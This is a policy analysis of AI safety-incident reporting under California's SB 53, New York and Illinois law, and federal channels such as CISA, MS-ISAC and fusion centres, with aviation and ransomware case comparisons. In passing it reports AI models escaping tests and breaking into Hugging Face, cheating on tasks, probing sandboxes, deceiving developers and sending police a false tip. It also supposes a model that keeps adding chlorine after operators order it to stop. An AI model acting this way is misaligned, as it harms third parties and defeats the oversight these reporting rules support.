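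The most detailed official proposals came on November 18, in a report that Newsom had commissioned by executive order in September. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts and consulted Cal OES, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report proposes emergency shutdown powers and expanded reporting of safety incidents. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

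That would make California's deadline a day shorter than those of New York and Illinois. But it would not have helped much in July, because a deadline counted from July 20 would have fallen on July 22, a day after OpenAI told the public. A shorter deadline is most useful when the law also covers early signs of trouble, so the choice of which incidents must be reported matters more than the length of the deadline.

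As of December 5, 2026, nobody has introduced a bill to make these changes, because legislators cannot do so until they return on December 7. At an October hearing on SB 53, Bauer-Kahan said her colleagues would introduce a comprehensive package as soon as the session began (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting". AVERI, a nonprofit working on independent AI audits, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers (Newsroom America, 2026, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*).

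A bill in Congress would leave a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face case when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. OpenAI's models escaped during a structured test, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require companies to report only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

### Should companies report near misses?

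Lawmakers had reasons for requiring harm. Injuries and large losses are fairly easy to recognise, so a company can tell whether it must report, and an agency with few AI specialists does not have to read about every odd thing a model does. Odd behaviour is very common in testing. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report that found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An OpenAI official told the August hearing that investigators were going through billions of agent actions after the July incident. If companies had to report every attempt to get around a restriction, Cal OES could easily miss the few that mattered.

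A harm threshold keeps warnings from the state while there is still time to use them. Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching the airport. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

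In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Most describe events in which nobody was hurt. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. NASA runs the system so that people do not have to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Airlines and other operators must separately notify federal investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, including fires in flight, even if nobody is injured.

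California would probably not need to handle close to 100,000 reports if it chose its reporting trigger carefully. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test logs and found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. This is one company's experience with one kind of test, but the governor's office also cites "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A small team could read dozens of reports. The total may grow as models become more capable, but an increase would be worth knowing about.

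It would therefore make sense to require a prompt report whenever a model gets into an outsider's systems without permission, whether or not anybody is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would also include stolen weights and loss of control without injury. To limit the burden, they suggest letting a company send a simple notice while it deals with the problem and a fuller account afterwards. Contained attempts, such as an agent probing its sandbox and failing to get out, could go into a periodic summary. The state could avoid creating a new system by adding counts of these attempts to the risk summaries that large developers already send Cal OES.

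The law should also cover less powerful models in at least some cases. Guru told legislators that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have required a report about it even if somebody had been injured.

Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search, but companies that expect trouble from what they find might still search less thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. California has not offered companies the kind of protection that the FAA gives pilots, and in November its attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by the company's agents. Promising never to sue over a reported incident would go too far, since a victim like Hugging Face may deserve a remedy. But the state could lower penalties for companies that report early and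 fully, which would give them more reason to come forward.

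## Would a report filed with a state reach the federal agencies that need it?

A report filed with California might reach the FBI or CISA, but SB 53 does not require Cal OES to send it to either. State officials decide case by case, and Cal OES does not appear to have published an agreement with any federal agency about sharing these reports. Federal agencies have no duty to tell states what they learn from testing AI models.

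### What happens to a report at Cal OES

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), Cal OES or the attorney general "may transmit" a developer's incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. Some caution is sensible, because a report that explains how a model got past its safeguards could help somebody do the same. But the law sets no deadline for the decision and does not require officials to explain why they chose not to share a report.

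The list of recipients does not include cities or counties. It does not seem to include New York or Illinois either, since "appropriate state agencies" presumably means California's own. Cal OES could still warn a county or another state in general terms, but it is less clear that it could share the report itself.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the exemption covers only the copies that California holds. Once the FBI has a copy, the federal Freedom of Information Act applies to it, and the FBI could withhold it only under federal exemptions, such as those for trade secrets and law enforcement records. These would probably protect most of a report, though a company could not be sure of that when it filed.

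The summaries of internal risk that large developers send Cal OES are harder to share. The clause on sharing covers incident reports and whistleblower reports, but not these summaries, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. A summary might show, for example, that a model had become much better at hacking months before its release. That information would be useful to the NSA, but a cautious lawyer at Cal OES might well advise against sharing it.

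The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that runs the reporting portal, must by law include representatives of the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires the center to work closely with Homeland Security's national cyber center, whose work CISA has taken over, and to share cyber threat information it receives from private companies. If a developer reported that its model was breaking into hospital networks, an FBI agent might therefore hear about it the same day.

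A report about a pathogen, or about a model that had deceived its developer, might contain no cyber threat information. The deception report would most naturally go to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which federal documents have recently called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Commerce has no guaranteed seat at the California center, although the director of Cal OES can add members without new legislation. The portal's public page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists what developers can submit but names no federal agency that would get a copy. An unpublished agreement may exist. Without one, whether the report reached the right federal agency could depend on who was on duty and whom they knew.

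California is also about to add a stricter secrecy rule. By January 1, 2027, the center must write an AI cybersecurity "playbook" that requires companies selling AI services to the state to share information about known threats and vulnerabilities in those services. Cyber threat information shared under the playbook may go only to approved state employees and contractors. The rule does not cover SB 53 reports, but the center could easily learn of the same flaw through both an SB 53 report and a vendor's warning under the playbook. Staff could then show the incident report to an FBI agent working at the center, but they could not show the agent the vendor's warning.

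A developer's employees can bypass Cal OES and report directly to a federal authority. SB 53 bars the developer from punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for making such a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the act has been breached.

Even a report that reaches the FBI promptly may not be much use to an investigator. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. An investigator trying to reconstruct what a model did would want the model's activity logs, which a "short and plain statement" cannot replace.

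### Could a federal report replace California's?

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* calls this a safe harbor. The federal rule can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require companies to report anything to California. Cal OES designates the rule by adopting a regulation, which it must revoke if the federal rule stops meeting these conditions.

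A company that wants to use the arrangement tells Cal OES that it intends to do so. After that, following the federal rule counts as complying with California's incident reporting section, and breaking the federal rule counts as breaking California law. The company would still have to send Cal OES its summaries of internal risk, because that duty is in a different section.

Federal guidance can qualify even if it is voluntary. If a large developer opted in, California's attorney general could then enforce that guidance against it.

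Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rule, and it has had few to choose from. In September, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) stated that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The closest candidate is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October. NIST is the standards institute that houses Commerce's AI center, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including "Notify Government".

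The guidance is stricter than SB 53 in one important respect. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and that the guidance also creates channels for reporting near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The July break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified as a control incident.

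However, the definition excludes anything an agent does on the instructions of its operator or an attacker. It would not cover a thief using stolen model weights to hurt people, although California's law does. Cal OES would therefore struggle to call the guidance equivalent overall, and it is unclear whether SB 53 would let the agency accept it for loss of control alone. If Cal OES designated a federal rule, California could also stop receiving its own copy of the reports. California would be wise to get a federal promise to share them first.

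### One incident in three states

Suppose a San Francisco company's frontier model controls the chlorine at water plants in California, New York and Illinois. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the company learns that the model has kept adding chlorine after operators told it to stop, and that people in all three states are in hospital. The company cannot yet rule out the same failure at other plants. This looks like a loss of control that has caused injury, which is a critical safety incident under all three states' laws.

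| Due | What the company owes | Who receives it | When the duty applies | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m. | Urgent warning under the three state laws | An appropriate authority, such as police or a public safety agency | If death or serious injury is imminent | Depends on the recipient |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | New York incident report | The Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred | Depends on New York's rules |
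| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Illinois incident report | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | As in New York | Depends on Illinois's rules |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Federal cyber incident report (CIRCIA) | CISA | Only if the rule is in force, and covers both the company and the event | Federal agencies; exempt from open records laws |
| Tuesday, March 9 | Securities filing (Form 8-K) | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Only for a listed company that judges a cyber incident material, here on March 3 | Everyone |
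| Tuesday, March 16 | California incident report | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials, and others if they choose to share it |

The federal cyber report is the least certain entry. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its statutory deadline for the rule, then missed the September target reported in SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still awaiting review there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident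 Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the rule would cover this event. CISA's 2024 draft would apply to water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so the three utilities might each have to report. Whether an AI developer would have to report depends on how the final rule defines the companies it covers. The utilities and the developer would also have to decide whether a model that ignores its operators has caused a "cyber incident" when no intruder was involved. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observed in June that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after the act passed.

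The securities rule, adopted in 2023, requires a listed company to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Google's parent company, for example, is listed, and Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026. The rule covers damage to a company's own information systems and data, so a chlorine overdose at someone else's plant might not trigger it.

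None of these duties specifically requires a report to the FBI. The company could send its urgent warning to the FBI, though the utilities or local health officials would be a better choice if no crime was suspected. The October guidance also suggests notifying the government, and the Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but neither the guidance nor that statement creates a legal duty.

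Every deadline in the table also starts when the company discovers or assesses the incident, not when it happens, so a report can meet its deadline and still arrive long after the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic test model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which had passed before anyone at the company noticed.

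### Which duties really conflict?

Most of the duties in the table duplicate each other without conflicting. The three state laws share a definition, so the company could write one account by Thursday morning and send it to all three states, 12 days before California's deadline. It could add technical details for CISA and leave sensitive ones out of a securities filing.

The secrecy rules are also more compatible than they look. California's exemption limits what the public can demand from the state but does not stop a company from telling investors about its own incident. The US Attorney General can let the company delay its securities filing if publicity would endanger national security or public safety. The company would still have to report to the states, but those reports need not become public.

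Different deadlines create a risk of inconsistent accounts. A company might blame a faulty sensor in its first report, then learn by the following week that the model had ignored a command. SB 53 deals with this reasonably well because it lets companies amend their reports, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

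A federal contract can limit what a company reports to the state. Under SB 53, the contract prevails if a duty under the act "strictly conflicts" with it. Suppose a model injures somebody during work for the Pentagon, and the contract forbids the company to discuss it. The word "strictly" suggests that the company must still report whatever the contract allows, perhaps that an injury occurred and when. But the company would itself decide what the contract allows, and Cal OES might never learn of the incident.

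### What federal testers know and states may not see

If the classified tests of cyber skills under Executive Order 14409 show that a model can disable a common type of water plant controller, federal agencies could know weeks before any state hears of it.

A state official could lawfully see such a finding but has no right to demand it. Under an order that President Obama signed in 2010, federal agencies can clear state and local officials to see classified information, usually up to the Secret level. Governors can see it without a background check. The official must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the federal agency must decide that they need the information for their work. If the NSA classified its results as Top Secret, most cleared state officials could not see them.

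Federal employees also commit a crime if they disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority, so they may not be allowed to pass on even an unclassified test result. The company itself could tell Cal OES what its own tests found, as long as it did not reveal classified information or break its agreement with the testers.

A state that saw the finding might still be unable to act on it. A cleared official at Cal OES could not explain to an uncleared plant manager why the plant should disconnect its controllers. Intelligence agencies often address this problem by writing an unclassified version that leaves out how they got the information. A short warning with the affected equipment and a recommended fix would be more useful to an emergency manager than the full test results. Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to write such a warning for the states.

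These restrictions also make it harder to combine the evidence. Cal OES may hold a developer's summary of a model's risks while the NSA holds classified test results for the same model. A conflict between the two would be worth knowing about, but possibly nobody could compare them.

### One report or several?

Companies have a reasonable case for filing a single report, because the engineers who can explain what went wrong are usually the ones trying to stop it during the first three days of an emergency. Infrastructure operators already complain about the reporting burden. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), participants at a panel held by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, heard that one cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. AI developers will also have to deal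 with three states.

Federal officials have promised to reduce the overlap among their own rules. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Under CIRCIA, a report to another federal agency can replace one to CISA if the two agencies have an agreement and the contents and deadlines are similar, but a report to a state cannot.

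Companies also worry about how others will use their reports. Hoefer notes that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. CIRCIA keeps required reports out of evidence in lawsuits. A separate 2015 federal law protects companies that share cyber threat information, and in November infrastructure associations urged Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). SB 53 gives companies no comparable protection in court.

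The states' best argument for direct notice is that they would run most of the response. Doctors treating chlorine injuries in Illinois need to know what happened on Monday, and if the report went only to CISA, they would depend on a depleted agency to pass it on. Federal agencies might also withhold details to protect an investigation. CIRCIA generally bars federal and state governments from using information obtained solely through a CIRCIA report to regulate the company that filed it, so California's attorney general would have good reason to want a separate copy.

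A common form could address much of both sides' concerns, since companies mainly object to writing several reports and states want to receive one. A company would fill it in once, within 72 hours, and send it to Cal OES, New York, Illinois and CISA at the same time. This would not settle the argument over lawsuits, and federal officials would have to agree on who should receive the form. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, has recommended making Commerce's AI center the lead agency for AI risks, which would at least give states an obvious place to send reports.

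Federal planners have not finished working out who should share incident information with whom. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing as future work, along with clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. States could ask NIST to clarify their responsibilities too.

SB 53 already allows Cal OES to share incident reports with federal agencies. Cal OES could adopt a rule now to send a copy of every report to the FBI and CISA within a day unless an official records a reason to withhold it. Congress set a similar deadline in CIRCIA, which gives CISA 24 hours to share the reports it receives with other appropriate federal agencies.

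## How do threat warnings travel between Washington and the states?

Federal cyber warnings reach state and local governments mainly through two channels. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a membership organisation, sends technical alerts to the people who run government networks. It lost its federal funding in 2025 and about 70% of its members by the following June. Fusion centres, where state, local and federal officials pool threat intelligence, mostly serve the police. Neither channel was designed for AI incidents, though both could carry warnings about some of them.

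### MS-ISAC without federal money

MS-ISAC's members include states, counties, school districts, public hospitals and police departments. When one member encounters a new threat, MS-ISAC alerts the others. Its security operations centre also helps members respond to attacks, and its sensors monitor their networks for signs of intrusion. The sensors also help federal agencies by detecting attacks on small governments that those agencies might otherwise never see.

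The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs MS-ISAC, a service that shares cyber threat information with states. Federal support for it began in 2005, and membership was free, according to Route Fifty's *'It's not over': Cyber info-sharing center begins 'next chapters'* (2026). The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, in March 2025, and that the remaining federal funding ended that September. CISA called this the "planned end" of its agreement with the nonprofit and promised to support states directly with grants, free tools and expert help. The nonprofit kept the service going, at a cost of roughly $1 million a month, and started charging for membership.

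MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state and territory, on the day its federal funding ended. By June 2026 it had 5,618, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Only 21 states remained members. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state spokeswoman called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not worth the price.

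Fees rise with a government's annual operating budget. Cybersecurity Dive reported increases of $1,500 to $12,495 for four of the price tiers. The lowest tier covers governments with budgets below $25 million, and 254 of its 1,592 members had free or discounted membership in June. A state can also buy one membership for all its local governments, and 16 states had done so by November. Cal OES pays for any public body in California to enrol. Texas bought a membership open to more than 6,000 public bodies, but it ran only through November 2026, according to GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*.

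For a time, federal rules made these fees harder to pay. In August 2025, Homeland Security barred states from spending their federal cyber grants on MS-ISAC. FEMA relaxed the ban in June 2026, letting states buy individual services but not a membership that bundled several together, according to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can't be used on 'bundled' services*. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security has since announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that grant money can also pay for membership.

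The nonprofit says the change has barely affected the quality of its intelligence. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because in June it was still collecting data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors. The governments that left have lost more. They can still read CISA's public advisories, but they no longer get MS-ISAC's monitoring or its help during an attack. This probably hurts small governments without their own security staff the most.

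### What fusion centres do

There are 80 fusion centres, at least one in every state. States and cities set them up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when investigators found that agencies had failed to share what they knew. State or local police usually run them, with analysts from other agencies and some federal staff. States and cities pay much of the cost, and many centres also use FEMA's homeland security grants.

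Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis posts intelligence officers to the centres and usually sponsors their staff's security clearances. Cleared staff can read classified reports on a secure terminal, but a county technician would have to wait for an unclassified version. The centres also send Washington information such as local reports of suspicious activity.

In July 2025 Homeland Security planned to cut its intelligence office from about 1,000 employees to 275. Police associations and Jewish organisations objected, and the department paused the plan within days. The cut would leave few officers to post outside Washington. The fusion centres would stay open, since they belong to the states, but their analysts would lose the colleagues who know whom to call at a federal agency and can press for an unclassified version of a warning.

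The evidence on how well fusion centres perform is old and fairly poor. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 13 months of reports that Homeland Security officers had drafted at the centres. Reviewers had cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, and the subcommittee found no draft that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, giving estimates from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2014 that FEMA still could not reliably account for the grant money the centres used.

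Homeland Security called the Senate report out of date, and the centres' supporters in Congress argued that it ignored most of their work, such as helping local police with investigations. That objection is fair, because the subcommittee judged the centres on what they sent to Washington and did not measure how well they passed federal warnings to local officials, the task that matters most in an AI incident.

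Civil liberties groups object that fusion centres collect information on people who have done nothing wrong. In 2009 Missouri's centre circulated a report on militias that mentioned supporters of Ron Paul, a Republican congressman, and the state police withdrew it after an outcry. Police files that hackers published in 2020 showed centres tracking racial justice protests. Defenders reply that each centre must have a privacy policy, and that federal rules require reasonable suspicion of a crime before a centre keeps a criminal intelligence file. But GAO found in 2023 that Homeland Security's intelligence office had skipped some of the privacy audits its own policy required.

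A warning about faulty software raises few of these concerns because it need not name anyone, but a bulletin about people who protest against data centres would raise all of them.

### How a warning reaches a county

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to find an unknown flaw in a popular firewall, and the agent starts breaking into county networks. The AI model's developer may well notice first. CNAS (2026) notes that Anthropic's monitoring detected the Chinese campaign that used Claude Code in 2025. The developer can close the attackers' accounts immediately, but it may hesitate to tell the government while its lawyers check what it can safely share.

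Say it calls the FBI and CISA on Monday. CISA's analysts confirm the flaw and ask the firewall's manufacturer for a fix. They must decide whether to warn the public before the fix is ready. A warning would let counties disconnect the firewall, but it might show other criminals where to look. If some of the evidence came from the NSA, officials have to remove classified details. The FBI may want to keep quiet while it watches the attackers. Any of these decisions could delay the warning by days.

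When CISA publishes an advisory, it sends it to MS-ISAC. In *Washington limits states' access to critical cyber resources*, retired admiral Mark Montgomery describes MS-ISAC as the organisation that ensures state and local bodies receive these advisories. MS-ISAC can add what its sensors have detected and send an alert to every member. Fusion centres may get the same warning through Homeland Security's network, but they would probably send it to police and emergency managers, who might not think to forward it to county network staff.

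A county in Washington State that has not bought its own MS-ISAC membership won't get the group's alerts. It could still hear from the state's security office, its firewall's manufacturer or CISA directly. Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap* reports that the agency promised to keep sharing information with MS-ISAC and to hold regular calls with state and local governments. Those calls help the county only if someone from it joins, and CISA has far fewer staff than it used to.

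Finally, someone at the county has to read the alert, find out whether the county owns that firewall and install the fix. Installing it might mean taking the network down overnight, including systems that the 911 centre uses. Jones's *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (2026) reports that state technology and security chiefs need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare. Small counties are often worse off than the states.

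This last step may well take the longest, and AI is making it harder. Quinlan's *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (2026) cites experts who advise state and local governments to treat outages as a "new normal", because people are finding software flaws much faster. A county that already has 50 urgent fixes waiting would gain little from receiving the next alert sooner. It needs people or software to make the fixes. In September the Center for Internet Security began testing AI tools for this kind of defence with OpenAI, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

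### The law that protects companies, and the grants that pay for fixes

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to ease company lawyers' worries about sharing warnings. It shields companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" (technical details such as the method an intruder used) with each other or with the government. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The public cannot obtain the shared details under federal or state records laws, so a company need not fear that warning a state will make those details public.

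Congress has kept the law in force through short extensions. It has done much the same for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which offered $1 billion over four years and helps state and local governments pay to fix the problems they are warned about.

| Date | 2015 information-sharing law | State and local cyber grants |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Expired | Expired |
| November 2025 | Revived until January 30, 2026 | Revived until January 30, 2026, with no money for new grants |
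| February 3, 2026 | Revived after a lapse of a few days, until September 30 | Extended until September 30 |
| September 2026 | Extended until December 11 | Not on the stopgap's list of extended laws |
| December 5, 2026 | Six days left, with no long-term renewal | States still asking Congress to reauthorize them |

Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that experts consulted for a GAO report on AI and cybersecurity favour a long renewal of the law, as do the infrastructure associations that lobbied Congress in November. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

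Companies can still share information if the law lapses, but without its protection. The effect of a lapse is hard to measure, and legal protection alone has not guaranteed much sharing. CISA built an automated system under the law for exchanging threat indicators. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the law was in force, partly because a major federal contributor stopped taking part. Homeland Security has created a new council where infrastructure operators can discuss threats with officials, but it lacks the liability protection of the council it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

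The grants lack money more than legal authority. Neither extension paid for new awards, and a House bill to continue the program through 2033 has stalled in the Senate. In June, state and local associations asked for $300 million for one year, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026). States must direct 80% of the money to local services, so new funding would help counties like the one with the faulty firewall. Technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress in November, citing AI-powered attacks, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

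GAO found that the program had provided nearly $172 million to 33 states and territories for almost 840 projects, according to a U.S. House committee report. Many of the projects were basic improvements, such as replacing old equipment or requiring a second proof of identity at login. These should stop some AI-enabled attacks as well as ordinary ones, but the number of projects does not show how many attacks they prevented.

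### Does either channel carry AI incidents?

MS-ISAC would carry a warning about the firewall whether or not the criminals used AI, because they were attacking computers. It is a less natural channel for a warning that a model running a water plant has stopped following its operators' instructions. Fusion centres have a wider remit and could circulate a bulletin about, for example, AI-generated calls impersonating police officers. But neither channel appears to have a separate system for reporting AI incidents or specialists assigned to assess them.

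The 2015 law has a similar limit. A trick that gets an AI model to help with hacking might count as a cyber threat indicator, because the definition covers methods of defeating a security control. Evidence that a model had deceived its developer during a test probably would not count, unless the deception also threatened a computer system. A company would have less legal protection for sharing that evidence, even though other developers and the states might badly want it.

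In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, written for the companies and agencies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Six months later, the AI Action Plan proposed the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center that Homeland Security is now planning and assigned it jointly to Homeland Security, Commerce's AI center and the White House cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

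In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the AI information-sharing center as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center does not appear to have opened since. Treasury's clearinghouse and the Super Intelligence Force's warning system are also planned, so an AI company could soon have three federal bodies to warn, with no assurance that any of them would pass the warning on to a county.

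IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the existing network. This makes sense for warnings about attacks, because MS-ISAC already has members, sensors and a way to reach network staff at night, and a new centre would have to start without them. A new centre would be more useful for problems inside AI models, which existing centres have little experience of judging.

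Either way, the warnings would have to reach local governments that cannot afford membership fees. Senator Mark Warner has proposed giving MS-ISAC $50 million a year. A smaller sum might be enough to restore free alerts, since the $10 million that CISA cut had covered about half of MS-ISAC's budget.

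## What do statewide ransomware attacks show about an AI emergency?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Between 2018 and 2025 it disabled much of Colorado's transport department, 23 local governments in Texas, many of Saint Paul's systems and dozens of Nevada state agencies. None of them paid. Their experience suggests that an emergency agency can help a great deal in a computer crisis, even if its staff cannot repair the computers. But these governments controlled the systems under attack and could disconnect them, and neighbouring states were free to help. In an AI incident, a state might lack both that control and its neighbours' help.

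### Four attacks

On February 18, 2018, a Colorado technician set up a temporary server for the transport department without the usual security controls. Attackers found it almost immediately and got in after about 40,000 password guesses. Three days later, employees turned on their computers and found ransom messages. According to The Colorado Sun, the state's chief information security officer, Debbi Blyth, refused to pay because the state had backups. Her team restored the system within a week and went home "feeling so victorious". The next morning they found the attackers throughout the network again. The team had searched only for the ransomware and missed other tools the attackers had left.

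Blyth then called the state's Office of Emergency Management, and Governor John Hickenlooper declared an emergency. The National Governors Association (2019) describes it as the first such declaration over a cyber attack. On March 3 the agencies formed a unified command, according to Cyberkraft's *Colorado DOT Lessons Learned from 2018 Ransomware Attacks* (2022), and by March 9 they had removed the malware. Blyth later said she wished she had called the emergency managers a week sooner.

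Texas officials called for help within hours of learning that ransomware had hit local governments. At 8:36 a.m. on August 16, 2019, the state's technology agency, the Department of Information Resources, learned of attacks on eight local governments. Eleven more reports arrived over the next two hours, and one town lost the system that controlled its water supply. Governor Greg Abbott declared a disaster shortly after 11 a.m. State and federal responders were working in the state operations centre by noon, the agency's director told a Senate committee (Crawford, 2020, *What States, Locals, and the Business Community Should Know and Do*). The attackers had reached most of the victims through one company that managed their computers.

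In Saint Paul, monitoring software flagged unusual activity on a water utility's backup server on July 25, 2025. When the attackers tried to encrypt other servers three days later, the city shut down its whole network. On July 29 the mayor declared a local emergency and Governor Tim Walz sent in the National Guard. The City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025) says more than 3,000 employees then reset their passwords in person, most of them in an auditorium, while Guard members helped check their devices. The city paid its staff on time and 911 kept working, but other services came back slowly. Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025) reports that the city had restored 75% of its systems by October 22.

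Nevada took much longer to notice its attacker. A state employee downloaded a fake version of a common IT tool on May 14, 2025, but the state did not discover the attack until August 24, according to the after-action report cited by NDTV. State offices paused in-person services the next day, though 911 remained available (State of Nevada, 2025). The Governor's Technology Office led the recovery, which took 28 days.

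| | Colorado transport department, 2018 | Texas local governments, 2019 | Saint Paul, 2025 | Nevada state government, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How officials found it | Ransom messages and failing databases | Reports from local governments | Monitoring software | System outages |
| Emergency declaration | Governor, March 1, eight days after discovery | Governor, the same morning | Mayor, four days after discovery; the governor activated the Guard that day | No declaration appears to have been announced |
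| Who led | State security chief, then a unified command under the emergency management director | State technology agency | City incident command | Governor's Technology Office |
| National Guard | About six members, for a week | Field teams, for about a week | 34 members, for 17 days | Role unclear |
| Federal agencies | FBI investigated; Homeland Security and FEMA assisted | FBI investigated; Homeland Security analysed the malware; FEMA observed | FBI investigated; CISA shared intelligence | FBI investigated; CISA searched for intruders |
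| Main services lost | Office computers, phones and payment systems | Local government computers and one water control system | City network, phones and online payments | In-person services, websites and phone lines |
| Recovery | 80% of systems after 31 days | All sites operational after 7 days | 75% of systems after 89 days | 28 days |
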